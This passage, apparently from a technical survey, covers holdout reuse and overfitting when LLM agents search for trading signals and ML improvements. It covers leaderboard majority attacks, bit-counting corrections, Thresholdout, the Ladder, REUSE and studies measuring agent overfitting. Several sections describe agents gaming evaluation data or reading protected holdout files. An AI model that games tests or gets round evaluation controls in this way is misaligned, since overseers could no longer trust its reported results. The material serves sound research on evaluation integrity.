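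The same trick works in machine-learning competitions, such as those hosted on Kaggle. Competitors submit predicted labels for a test set. A public leaderboard shows their score on part of it, and the organisers keep the rest for the final ranking. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a competitor who submits k random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps the lists that did no worse than a coin toss, and submits their majority vote. If the leaderboard uses n labels, the vote's error rate on them falls below one half by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The composite signal's daily Sharpe ratio grows at the same rate, since it is 0.80 × √(k/n), where n is the number of days. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) calls this method the majority attack.

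Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a test set of 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public leaderboard. The final submission scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but only at chance on the other 8,000. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports a version that inverts the losing submissions, as in the signal example. With 1,000 labels, the leaderboard score climbed from 0.5 to 0.8 within 1,000 submissions. The formula for signals predicts almost the same result, since the vote on each label favors the correct answer by 0.80 standard deviations on average and is therefore right about 79% of the time.

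### Counting what the agent could have learned

Correcting for the number of trials fails because the agent tested 101 signals but could have ended up with any of 2^100 composites, one for each pattern of wins and losses. A valid correction has to cover all of them.

Suppose the agent learns nothing from the holdout except b yes-or-no answers, or b bits. There are at most 2^b possible sequences of answers. If everything else stays fixed, including the search data and the random numbers used to sample from the language model, each sequence leads to one final signal. In principle, someone could list all these signals before opening the holdout by giving the agent every possible sequence. The signal the agent submits is always on this fixed list, so Bonferroni applies. Testing that signal at level α/2^b keeps the chance of accepting a worthless one to at most α, however the agent used the answers.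 Sun and colleagues base their error control for self-improving agents on the same argument.

| Answers the agent received | Possible histories | Sharpe ratio needed over five years | Chance that a signal with a true ratio of 1.0 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.74 | 72% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 61% |
| 5 | 32 | 1.32 | 24% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 5% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 2.39 | 0.1% |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 5.25 | almost none |

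After 100 answers the required ratio is 5.25, so the composite, at 3.6, correctly fails. For large b, the required ratio grows roughly as 1.18 × √(b/T), while the composite gains 0.80 × √(b/T) from the same b answers. The bound is therefore somewhat too strict for this attack, but any test that is valid for every agent must have a required ratio that grows at least in proportion to √(b/T).

The argument assumes that the agent learns about the holdout only through the counted answers, so it does not cover a language model trained on data from the holdout years.

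### If the agent sees one pass or fail

A holdout keeps almost all of its value if the agent learns only that its first signal failed. If the agent then revises the signal and tests it once more, the revised signal needs a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 instead of 0.74 to pass.

Repeated failures also need a smaller correction than the table implies, provided the search stops at the first pass. An agent on its tenth attempt must have failed nine times, so each attempt has only one possible history and there are ten possible tests in all. Counting trials is therefore enough, and the Bonferroni threshold is 1.15 on each attempt, the same as for a fixed batch of ten signals. The full 2^b applies when the search continues after a pass, since the agent can then learn from any mixture of passes and failures.

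Telling the agent why a signal failed on the holdout raises the ratio required to pass. Suppose each failure comes with one of eight reasons, such as high turnover or a large drawdown. There are then eight possible histories after one failure, 64 after two and about 134 million after nine. To cover all ten attempts, the required ratio rises from 1.15 to about 2.8. A system can give explanations that depend only on the signal's definition or the search data without raising the required ratio.

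### If the agent sees scores every round

A Sharpe ratio reported to two decimals can take about 300 values between −1.5 and 1.5, so each score gives the agent about 8 bits of information. After ten rounds, the agent has received about 82 bits, and its next signal would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.8 to pass. Hardly any real signal has a ratio that high, so the holdout is no longer useful for confirming the agent's signals.

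Showing the agent a chart of daily profits is even worse. After a single look at heavy losses in March 2020, it can add a volatility filter that happens to switch the signal off that month, and it will have a sensible economic explanation for the filter.

A holdout still has some uses after the agent has seen its results. The agent wrote its first batch of signals before any score came back, so an ordinary correction for the size of that batch remains valid. Tuning on the holdout tends to push scores up, so a signal that still does badly after ten rounds is probably a poor one. The holdout years can also serve as extra search data, as long as the final test uses other data.

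The figure of 4.8 covers the worst possible agent. An agent that makes small, sensible changes will usually inflate its results much less, but the holdout cannot show how much less, because any score the agent has tuned on may be inflated.

### If someone carries the result into a new search

After a disappointing holdout result, people often start again with a new agent that has no memory of the old one. This does not help if the person who starts it has seen the result. *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door* (2026), an essay about a project to recognise songs in concert recordings, argues that contamination stays with the claim and everything derived from it. Deleting the result, opening a new code branch or asking a different agent to rerun the test does not undo it, because the result has already influenced development.

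Files derived from contaminated results are contaminated too. The song project deleted 1,120 derived files, including cached audio features, after its evaluation failed twice, though one failure was an invalid measurement and not a leak. One integrity check had passed only because both numbers it compared came from the same contaminated computation. In a signal search, any library of approved signals, ranking of candidates or set of agent notes on what worked is contaminated if holdout results went into it.

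Sometimes a researcher can count how much information they pass on from the holdout. Suppose they tell a new agent only which of eight themes did best on it. That is 3 bits, so the new agent's final signal needs a ratio of 1.12. More often, the researcher reads the whole report and rewrites the prompt, and nobody can list the prompts they would have written after a different result. The safe choice is then to treat the holdout as search data.

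According to the essay, opened data can still serve an unrelated question. A recording used to tune the song recogniser could be a fair test of software that removes crowd noise. For trading signals, this exception is narrow. If an agent has data showing that expensive growth stocks collapsed in 2022, it can use that fact in almost any stock signal. An opened holdout should therefore count as opened for all later searches on the same market and years.

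### What the theory allows

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) examines how many averages, such as a signal's mean return, an analyst can estimate accurately from n data points when each question may depend on earlier answers. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, their number can grow exponentially with n before accuracy suffers, so a batch of 10,000 signals needs only a slightly higher threshold than a batch of 1,000. If the analyst adapts after seeing exact averages, even once, accuracy can fail when the number of questions is comparable to n. For example, if the composite combined as many worthless signals as there are days in the holdout, its annual Sharpe ratio on the holdout would be about 12.7.

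They also proved that a system can answer far more adaptive questions if it adds noise to its answers in a way that satisfies differential privacy, which guarantees that changing any single data point barely changes the probability of any output. Because no single day has much effect on the answers, it also has little effect on the signals that an agent builds from them, so the agent can't fit the peculiarities of particular days. With this protection, the number of accurately answered questions can grow almost exponentially with n again, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data. A practical version that adds independent noise to each answer can handle a number of questions roughly proportional to n².

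*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no computationally efficient method can use a holdout of n samples to accurately answer many more than n³ questions from an analyst who is free to base each question on earlier answers. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that limit to roughly n², which is close to the number that known efficient methods can answer.

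With 1,260 days, n² is about 1.6 million, but these results describe only how the limits grow. They leave out constants, and the limits depend heavily on the accuracy required. Suppose an agent asks 100 adaptive questions and needs to estimate each signal's share of winning days to within ten percentage points. If the missing constant is one, the practical method of Dwork and colleagues needs about 31,000 days, or over 120 years. Even ten points is much too coarse, because few signals win on as many as 55% of days. These guarantees suit data sets with millions of independent records better than a few years of daily returns.

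The impossibility results apply to an analyst who extracts as much as possible from every answer. An LLM agent has no particular reason to do this, so we also need to know how much real agents overfit.

### How much agents overfit in practice

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, measured this directly, using statistical analyses instead of trading signals. They took real records from four databases, including Amazon reviews and Formula 1 results, and randomly assigned an imaginary treatment, so its true effect was zero. An LLM then had ten rounds to improve how the analysis adjusted for each unit's history, and it saw the estimated effect and p-value after each round. At the end it told a product team whether the effect was significant, and any "yes" was a false positive.

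Eleven LLMs each analysed 240 such experiments. When they searched on the complete data, their false-positive rates ranged from 9.6% to 12.5% (11.1% pooled). When the data instead arrived in ten batches and the LLM had to fix the analysis of each batch before seeing it, the rates ranged from 5.4% to 7.9% (6.8% pooled). The LLMs' first analyses, written before they had seen any results, had a false-positive rate of 7.5%, so something other than the search accounts for part of the excess over 5%.

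He and colleagues also took the analyses the LLMs wrote under the batch rule, reran them on the complete data and reported the most significant one. The false-positive rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%. The earlier protection therefore came from the order of events rather than from better analyses.

A pooled rate of 11.1% is about what two independent tests would produce, which is mild for ten rounds of search. But the LLMs could change only the adjustment in a fixed comparison between two groups, so successive analyses gave similar answers. An agent that proposes trading signals decides which stocks to buy and when, so it has many more ways to fit the noise, and the study probably understates the problem for signals.

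Machine-learning agents show a larger gap between validation and test results. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) tested agents on 22 past Kaggle competitions from the MLE-bench benchmark. The agents improved their solutions using validation scores they computed themselves. Over 24 hours, the medal rate implied by those scores kept rising, while the rate on the real test set levelled off and then fell slightly. Choosing the final solution by its test score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Using test scores throughout the search would have raised it by 9.4 to 16.6 points, with the largest gains for agents that always built on the current best solution.

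These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because the comparison picks the solution with the best test score and then reports that same score, which partly reflects luck on the test set.

A follow-up, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that most of the gap had another cause. Its system split the data once, hid the labels and did all the scoring itself. The agents saw each solution's score on one-tenth of the data, and the final choice was based on a separate tenth. Between 24 and 72 hours, the agents' average position on the Kaggle leaderboards rose from the 72nd to the 76th percentile with these rules, and went from the 57th to the 56th without them. Choosing the final solution by the scores the agents had seen worked almost as well as choosing it on the separate tenth. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from noisy and inconsistent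 scoring, including bugs that produced perfect scores, and not from agents memorising the validation data. They warn that real overfitting could still appear with more computing power.

These agents saw scores from the same data for three days and hardly overfitted. Blum and Hardt had earlier found little overfitting among people in a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, where the public and final scores generally differed by no more than chance would explain. They suggest that competitors learn very little from the leaderboard if they use it only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best.

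### Bertran, Roth and Wu's explanation

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose that agents rarely overfit because successful strategies have short descriptions. An agent may see hundreds of scores, but it often ends up using a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of model and a training schedule. Only a limited number of strategies can fit into a short message, so the counting argument above limits how much of such a strategy's score can be due to luck.

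They tested this with two experiments on eight data sets, including census data, images and text. In the first, an explorer agent searched for good models using validation scores. A second agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a message of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, which had never seen the validation data or the explorer's code, then tried to reproduce the result from that message and the training data. All three agents were instances of Claude Opus.

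With a 32-token message, the third agent matched the explorer to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints, each taken when the explorer set a new best score. For one language model with about 30 customised settings, 16 tokens were enough, and performance fell sharply at 8. With no message, the third agent matched only the explorer's first attempt, so the messages contained useful information.

In the second experiment, the explorer received one bit per submission, showing whether the model beat the previous best. On all eight data sets, it did as well as or slightly better than an explorer that saw full scores. With at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement, far fewer than 2^50. This number is small enough to guarantee accuracy to within 0.6 to 2.5 percentage points on the five classification tasks. The actual gaps between validation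 and holdout were at most 1.9 points.

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make their explanation fail. They gave explorers the validation data itself, told them to maximise the score above all else, and on several tasks made the data smaller or noisier. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the holdout result. None of these 38 inflated results could be reproduced from a 128-token message. The test also wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64 checkpoints. The experiment changed several conditions at once, so it can't separate the effect of the aggressive prompt from that of direct access to the data.

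### Whether this carries over to markets

The counting argument also applies to markets, but the same number of bits weakens the evidence far more there because returns contain so little information. If an image classifier gets 94% of 5,000 validation images right, the evidence that its true accuracy exceeds 90% remains significant after a correction for about 64 bits of feedback. A signal with a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.0 over five years remains significant only up to a correction for about 2 bits, and one with a ratio of 2.0 up to just under 14.

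If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single token can distinguish 100,000 alternatives, which is nearly 17 bits. The best of 100,000 worthless signals would show a Sharpe ratio of almost 2.0 over five years. One token would be enough to name that signal, so a short description doesn't protect against data snooping.

The reproduction test would also miss this kind of overfitting. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, the message described how to train a model, and the third agent had to train its own on separate data. But a trading signal is often just a formula. If the message reads "rank stocks by 37-day return minus 11-day volume change", another agent will rebuild the same signal and get the same inflated result. The test makes more sense for a signal produced by a trained model, but a few settings that did well by luck would still fit easily into the message.

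Market data also violate the assumption behind Bertran and colleagues' guarantee that validation examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. A five-year holdout of 500 stocks contains 630,000 daily returns, but because stocks move together, it holds far less evidence than 630,000 independent returns would. The distribution also changes over time, so even a valid test covers only the conditions of the holdout years.

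There is reason to expect less overfitting than in the worst case, because agents tend to propose variations on familiar ideas, as in Gençay's searches. They are unlikely to assemble the composite of 100 reversed signals by accident. But even mild overfitting matters when a good signal's true ratio is around 1.0, and nobody can measure its extent without new data.

Bertran and colleagues obtained useful guarantees with limits of 50 one-bit answers and seven improvements. Under the same limits, a signal would need a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7 on a five-year holdout. A signal with a true ratio of 1.0 would reach that less than once in 10,000 attempts.

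## Limiting what the agent learns so that a holdout can be used again

A holdout loses value when its results reach the agent, so every method of protecting it limits what the agent learns from it. The strictest method is to open the holdout once, after the search has ended. Looser methods let the agent submit many signals but tell it very little about each one. The required Sharpe ratios below allow a 5% chance of accepting at least one worthless signal over the whole search, and they assume five years of daily returns unless stated otherwise.

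### A holdout that opens once

Zhang's system protects its holdout in five steps:

1. Before the first proposal, the operator fixes the data periods, trading costs, trial budget and gates, which are rules that a candidate must pass. Changing any of them starts a new campaign.
2. The agent searches the discovery data until the trial budget runs out.
3. The system takes the candidates that passed every discovery gate, ranks them by their weakest gate result and freezes at most three.
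4. Only those candidates go on to the validation data, where the system divides the 5% error rate by their number.
5. The search program stops there, because it has no access to the holdout. When the operator decides to open it, the system writes a permanent receipt before it reads any data. A crash after that point still uses up the holdout.

The system has to log the receipt before it reads the data. Otherwise, an operator could see a bad result, stop the program before it logged anything, and try again.

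The clearest case is the options rule whose Sharpe ratio fell from 3.34 in validation to 0.26 on the holdout. On Mondays and Tuesdays, it sold a put option on QQQ that expired the same day and bought a cheaper one to cap the loss, but only when the income from the pair exceeded 10% of the gap between their strike prices. On the holdout, the average profit per trade fell from about 5% of the gap to 0.5%. The rule still passed eight of the nine holdout gates, and it made money even with doubled costs or without its best day. But it lost money in one half of the holdout period, and Zhang rejected it. Under a looser standard, such as any profit on the holdout, it would have passed.

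The validation ratio of 3.34 was weaker evidence than it looked, because over six months it is only about 2.4 standard errors above zero. The holdout also covered six months. A signal needs a ratio of 2.3 to pass a one-sided test on that much data, and one with a true ratio of 1.0 passes only 17% of the time. Opening a holdout only once keeps the test valid, but six months is still too short to detect such a signal reliably.

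Zhang also reports mistakes that other researchers could easily repeat. In one case, the system had saved the frozen specification of the options rule in a temporary folder, and the file was gone when it came time to open the holdout. Zhang rebuilt the specification, checked on the discovery data that its Sharpe ratio matched the recorded one to six decimal places, and only then read the holdout. This repair was sound because it relied on data that the search had already used. Running a guessed specification on the holdout would have left room to guess again after seeing the result.

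In another campaign, Zhang opened the holdout for an overnight S&P 500 options trade under time pressure, after measuring trading costs on a single night. The trade failed, and Zhang could no longer run a clean test with a better cost estimate. Zhang now measures costs before opening any holdout. In a third campaign, Zhang left the holdout unopened because every technical-analysis rule had already failed in validation and no holdout result could have changed the decision.

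Zhang's system marks a holdout period as used only for the candidate it tested on that period. This rule is too narrow, because an opened period is also no longer clean for later searches on the same market.

### A holdout outside the agent's workspace

Software rules protect a holdout only if the agent can't get around them, and an agent that writes its own code may be able to read any file on the machine. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, avoided the problem by assembling the holdout after the search ended.

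The agent's task was to combine 23 professional forecasters' predictions of euro area GDP growth into one forecast. It could edit only one script. A fixed program scored each version on the years 2000 to 2016, and the agent kept the changes that reduced the error. Three separate runs of Claude Code made 661 attempts in total. Shin then collected data for 2017 to 2025 and scored the final methods on them. The table shows each method's error divided by the error of a simple average of the forecasters, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

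| Run | Attempts | Search data | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

On the holdout, runs 1 and 2 beat every benchmark from the original study, but by much less than on the search data. Run 2's improvement shrank from 49% to 19%. Run 3 had looked better than run 1 on the search data but did worse than the simple average on the holdout. Late in the search, run 3 had blended in a second forecasting method, which lowered its error on the search data but raised it on the holdout.

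None of the holdout improvements is statistically significant. The one-sided p-values for runs 1 and 2 are 0.18 and 0.13, even before a correction for testing three methods. Shin points out that 36 quarters give the test little power and treats the p-values as descriptive.

The language model may still have learned from its training data how the euro area economy did after 2016. An agent with internet access could also download the figures, so Shin suggests disabling the internet and restricting file permissions during a search.

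### Separate pieces or repeated use

If the one test fails, the agent may still have other signals worth testing. In that case, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) requires that a candidate changed in response to a test result get either new data or a method that accounts for reusing the old data. The paper does not test this rule on a real agent.

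Giving each test of a trading signal new data often means splitting the holdout. Five one-year pieces allow five tests, and a signal needs a Sharpe ratio of 2.33 to pass. If the researcher instead runs all five tests on the full five years, tells the agent only whether each signal passed, and stops at the first pass, a signal needs a Sharpe ratio of only 1.04. The correction for five tests is the same either way, but the threshold is lower because each test uses five times as much data.

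If the agent has to see scores, it is better to test each signal on a separate piece of the holdout than to reuse the same data. After the agent has seen four Sharpe ratios to two decimals, its fifth signal would need a ratio of about 3.0 on the reused data, compared with 2.33 on a fresh year.

### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout that returns scores without giving away much about the holdout. The analyst can do anything with the search data but can reach the holdout only by asking for averages of quantities between 0 and 1, such as a signal's share of winning days. The operator chooses a threshold and a budget, and the procedure handles each question as follows:

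1. It computes the average on the search data and on the holdout.
2. It adds random noise to the threshold and compares the result with the gap between the two averages.
3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the average from the search data.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout average plus some noise and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is four percentage points and a signal wins on 56% of days in the search data. If it wins on 53% of holdout days, the agent gets back 56%, which it already knew, and learns only that the two periods roughly agree. If it wins on 51% of holdout days, the agent gets a figure near 51% and the budget shrinks by one. The noise provides the differential privacy described earlier. Because confirmations reveal so little, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the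 holdout, but the number of overfitted candidates can grow only about as fast as the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes this limit and proposes a related procedure for a wider class of hypotheses.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise, using 10,000 random variables, random yes-or-no labels, and 10,000 examples each for training and the holdout. A simulated analyst kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. On an ordinary holdout, its measured accuracy was above 63%, although the true figure was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four points of the truth. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

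Thresholdout is too coarse for trading signals. A signal with a Sharpe ratio of 1.0 wins on only about 52.5% of days if its returns are normally distributed. With a threshold of four percentage points, a signal could have a ratio of 1.6 on the search data and zero on the holdout, and Thresholdout would often return the search-data score unchanged. A smaller threshold needs more data. For 100 questions with answers accurate to ten percentage points and a budget of one, the formula in the proof requires about 1.4 million trading days, or 5,500 years. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof are not meant for direct use. Their experiment used looser settings, which have no guarantee.

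### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards. It shows a score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best. Applied to Sharpe ratios, with a starting best of zero, it works like this:

1. The operator sets a step size, such as 0.5.
2. The agent submits a signal, and the Ladder computes its Sharpe ratio on the holdout.
3. If the ratio beats the best so far by more than the step, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and shows it as the new best.
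4. Otherwise, it shows the old best again.

If the best ratio so far is 1.0, a signal with a ratio of 1.3 is reported as 1.0, and a signal with a ratio of 1.62 is reported as 1.5. The agent therefore can't build a composite of worthless signals by collecting small lucky gains.

Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder against a version of the majority attack described earlier, using 4,000 labels, and found only a small bias. Each time a random submission sets a new best score, later ones are less likely to beat it, so the attacker gets few useful answers. Blum and Hardt also recomputed the leaderboard of a real Kaggle contest with the Ladder, and the rankings barely changed.

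In that experiment, the step varied with the data, and a submission had to beat the previous best by one standard error of the difference between them, which corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15. Blum and Hardt call this test heuristic because it ignores both the repeated testing and the dependence on earlier answers. The Ladder with a fixed step has a proven error bound, but with 1,260 days and 100 submissions it guarantees the estimate of a signal's share of winning days only to within about 30 percentage points.

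Counting the possible histories gives a more useful figure. If the Ladder shows only multiples of 0.5 up to a maximum of 3.0, 100 submissions can produce about 1.7 billion histories. The next signal then needs a Sharpe ratio of 2.9 to pass a valid test, or 2.2 if the step is 1.0. If the agent had instead seen ten exact scores, the signal would need 4.8, so the Ladder is much safer.

All agents that share a holdout should also share one Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* shows that if one competitor holds several accounts, the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Twenty agents that exchange notes but each have their own Ladder are equivalent to one competitor with twenty accounts.

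### Limiting the number of acceptances

Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler procedure, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout and limits how often the rarer answer can occur. In a signal search, the rarer answer is that a signal is accepted.

Without a limit on acceptances, 100 rounds have 2^100 possible histories. With at most three acceptances, there are 166,751, made up of one history with no acceptance, 100 with one, 4,950 with two and 161,700 with three. Dividing 5% by 166,751 gives a p-value threshold of 0.0000003, so a signal needs a Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 on a five-year holdout. If the search stops at the third acceptance, the same threshold covers every decision, because only 166,750 different tests are possible.

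| Acceptances before the search stops (100 rounds) | Possible tests | Sharpe ratio needed | Chance that a signal with a true ratio of 1.5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.47 | 53% |
| 2 | 5,050 | 1.91 | 18% |
| 3 | 166,750 | 2.23 | 5% |
| 5 | about 79 million | 2.72 | 0.3% |

The threshold can be lower for the first acceptance and higher for later ones, as long as the total error stays at 5%. Someone who needs only one good signal should therefore allocate nearly all of that 5% to the first acceptance.

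### REUSE

Sun and colleagues built their system, REUSE, on the same counting argument. It tests proposed changes to an AI system. In each round, the agent proposes K candidates, and REUSE checks whether each one beats the current version, rather than a benchmark of zero, on a fixed evaluation set. If any pass, it promotes the one with the largest gain. The agent learns only which candidate REUSE promoted, if any.

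The allowed error for each comparison is

α × w × v / [C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

Here t is the round and p is the number of promotions so far. C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the rounds in which those promotions happened, and K^p is the number of ways to choose the promoted candidates. One more factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The weights w = 1/[t(t + 1)] and v = 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] split the allowed error rate across rounds and promotion counts, so the operator doesn't have to fix the number of rounds or promotions in advance. In round 3, after one promotion and with eight candidates per round, there are 16 possible histories and 128 possible comparisons. Each comparison gets an error rate of about 0.000005.

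REUSE splits this error equally between the test and a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With one candidate per round, a trading signal would need a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 in the first round and about 2.9 for a third acceptance in round 100. The 2.9 is higher than the 2.2 above because the weights also reserve some error for rounds and promotions that may never happen.

The same thing happens outside finance. Suppose two classifiers give different results on 10% of 2,000 test cases. By Sun and colleagues' formula, with eight candidates per round, REUSE can reliably detect an improvement of about 2.7 percentage points in the first round. By round 100, after three promotions, the improvement has to be about 6 points to be reliably detected.

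Sun and colleagues also prove that no test based on a simple threshold can avoid most of this cost. Their proof uses an agent that sees only promotion decisions. The agent attaches a small worthless change to each genuine improvement, sized so that the candidate passes only if the worthless part happens to look good on the evaluation set. After enough promotions, it combines the worthless changes that passed into one candidate, which passes unless the threshold has risen fast enough.

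They tested REUSE on a classification task, predicting forest type from map data. A small language model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a machine-learning program, for 200 rounds. They repeated each search 30 times and measured the true gains on 50,000 separate examples. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on those examples.

| Rule for promotion | False promotions in 30 runs (2,000 test cases) | True gain, points | False promotions in 30 runs (10,000 test cases) | True gain, points |
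|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in each round | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni over all 1,600 tests | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With 2,000 test cases, about one in five promotions under the best-candidate rule was false. The final gain was still the same as with REUSE, so the false promotions did little lasting harm. They would do more harm in a signal search, because most candidates are worthless and each one costs money to trade.

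The experiment doesn't show that adaptive reuse caused the false promotions. The Bonferroni correction, which doesn't account for adaptivity, also made no false promotions, and a 5% test with no correction made only four in about 190 promotions. But on the smaller test set, Bonferroni achieved only a third of REUSE's gain.

REUSE's statistics may not explain that difference. With eight candidates per round, REUSE's threshold for a first promotion is looser than Bonferroni's only in the first six rounds, and its threshold for later promotions is always stricter. Much of the gain probably comes from the different conditions the agents worked under. The agent paired with REUSE didn't see scores from the evaluation set, couldn't resubmit old configurations, and had to clear a threshold on separate development data. In practice, an agent may do better to screen its ideas on plentiful search data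 and submit only the strongest to the holdout.

### Whether market returns meet the assumptions

REUSE's guarantee assumes that the evaluation cases are independent draws from one distribution, that they are independent of the data used in the search, and that the agent learns only the decisions. Good engineering can ensure the third, but market returns don't satisfy the first two. Volatile days cluster, and the holdout years involve many of the same companies and investors as the search years.

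The counting argument holds up better than the rest of the method when returns are serially correlated. Dwork and colleagues point out that their version of it makes no assumption about how the data arise. It only needs a test that would be valid for each signal if that signal had been fixed in advance. For returns, this means replacing REUSE's test with one that allows for serial correlation. If the correlation between one day's return and the next is 0.1, the ratio needed after 100 rounds with three acceptances rises from 2.23 to 2.47.

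Making the test accurate at a p-value of 0.0000003 is a harder problem. Resampling the returns would take more than three million resamples to measure a p-value that small, and five years contain only 60 month-long blocks to resample. The result then depends on assumptions about extreme returns that can't be checked against the data, so a threshold that covers ten tests is much more trustworthy than one that covers 166,750.

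Thresholdout is more exposed to dependence in the data, because its accuracy proof assumes independent data points. Kontorovich, Sadigurschi and Stemmer (2022), in *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, show that differential privacy still prevents overfitting with some dependent data, but give a case where it fails. They also extend the link between short transcripts and valid results to dependent data, which supports procedures that return only a few bits. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (2025) notes that researchers still understand the correlated case far less well than the independent one.

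### Choosing a procedure

The table below gives the measured Sharpe ratio a signal needs to pass, for different holdout lengths and numbers of looks. It assumes independent returns, so the real requirements are somewhat higher. A signal has an even chance of passing when its true ratio equals the figure in the table.

If a good signal has a true ratio of 1.0, a two-year holdout supports only one test, which the signal passes only 41% of the time. With five years, the researcher can test three finalists once, or allow about ten pass-or-fail looks and accept that the signal has a 37% chance of passing. Ten years can support 100 looks if the search stops at the first acceptance, and twenty years leave some room for a second or third acceptance. A researcher who can wait for new returns can also use anytime-valid tests, such as those in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (2026), which remain correct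 however often the researcher checks them as data arrive.

| Looks at the holdout | Procedure | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, one signal | One-use holdout | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 1, three finalists | One-use holdout with Bonferroni | 1.51 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Pass or fail, stop at the first acceptance | 1.82 | 1.15 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 100 | Pass or fail, stop at the first acceptance | 2.33 | 1.47 | 1.04 | 0.74 |
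| 100 | Pass or fail, up to three acceptances | 3.53 | 2.23 | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| 100 | Ladder with a step of 0.5 | 4.63 | 2.93 | 2.07 | 1.46 |
| 10 | Exact scores (not recommended) | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

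## Leaks that no multiple-testing correction detects

A multiple-testing correction estimates how good a result luck could produce, but does not check whether anyone could have made the trades. A leak, or look-ahead, occurs when a backtest uses information that nobody had on the date of the trade. Leaks can come from errors in the code or data and, with an LLM agent, from the language model's memory.

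### A planted signal that passed every test

Gencay planted a signal that traded large US stocks using the next day's returns. The search data covered 2017 to 2021, and the holdout covered 2022 to 2025.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio on search data | Sharpe ratio on holdout | DSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted look-ahead signal | 34.7 | 51.5 | 1.00 |
| Holding an S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Momentum without look-ahead | −0.07 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
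| Random weights | 0.06 | −0.09 | 0.46 |

The planted signal also passed the test for the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO).

The DSR could not have rejected the planted signal, and nothing in its formula depends on when the data became available. With 1,000 trials over five years, the best Sharpe ratio expected from luck is 1.46. The signal's ratio of 34.7 has a standard error of about 0.8 if returns are normal, so it lies about 40 standard errors above that threshold. The threshold rises so slowly with the number of trials that it would take more than 10^1,200 trials to bring the DSR below 0.95. Including the planted signal among 100 worthless trials widens the measured spread of ratios from 0.447 to about 3.5, but this raises the threshold only to about 8.8.

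The PBO also misses the leak, because a signal that uses future data every day ranks first in both halves of every split, giving a PBO of zero, the best possible value. The holdout misses it too, because the leak also raises returns there. All these tests check for a positive mean in the simulated returns, which these returns have.

Gencay suggests that a two-digit Sharpe ratio should make a reader suspect the data. Smaller leaks are harder to notice. If the signal used future data on one day in ten and was worthless on the others, its Sharpe ratio would be about 2.9. That looks plausible, and it exceeds the 2.20 that the DSR requires after 1,000 trials.

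### Timing errors that survive a split by date

In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much common timing errors inflate a backtest. They trained models on past stock prices and tested them on later years, from 2016 to 2024, in the US and China. In the version without timing errors, they used the model to score stocks after the market closed and bought at the next morning's open. They then broke one rule at a time.

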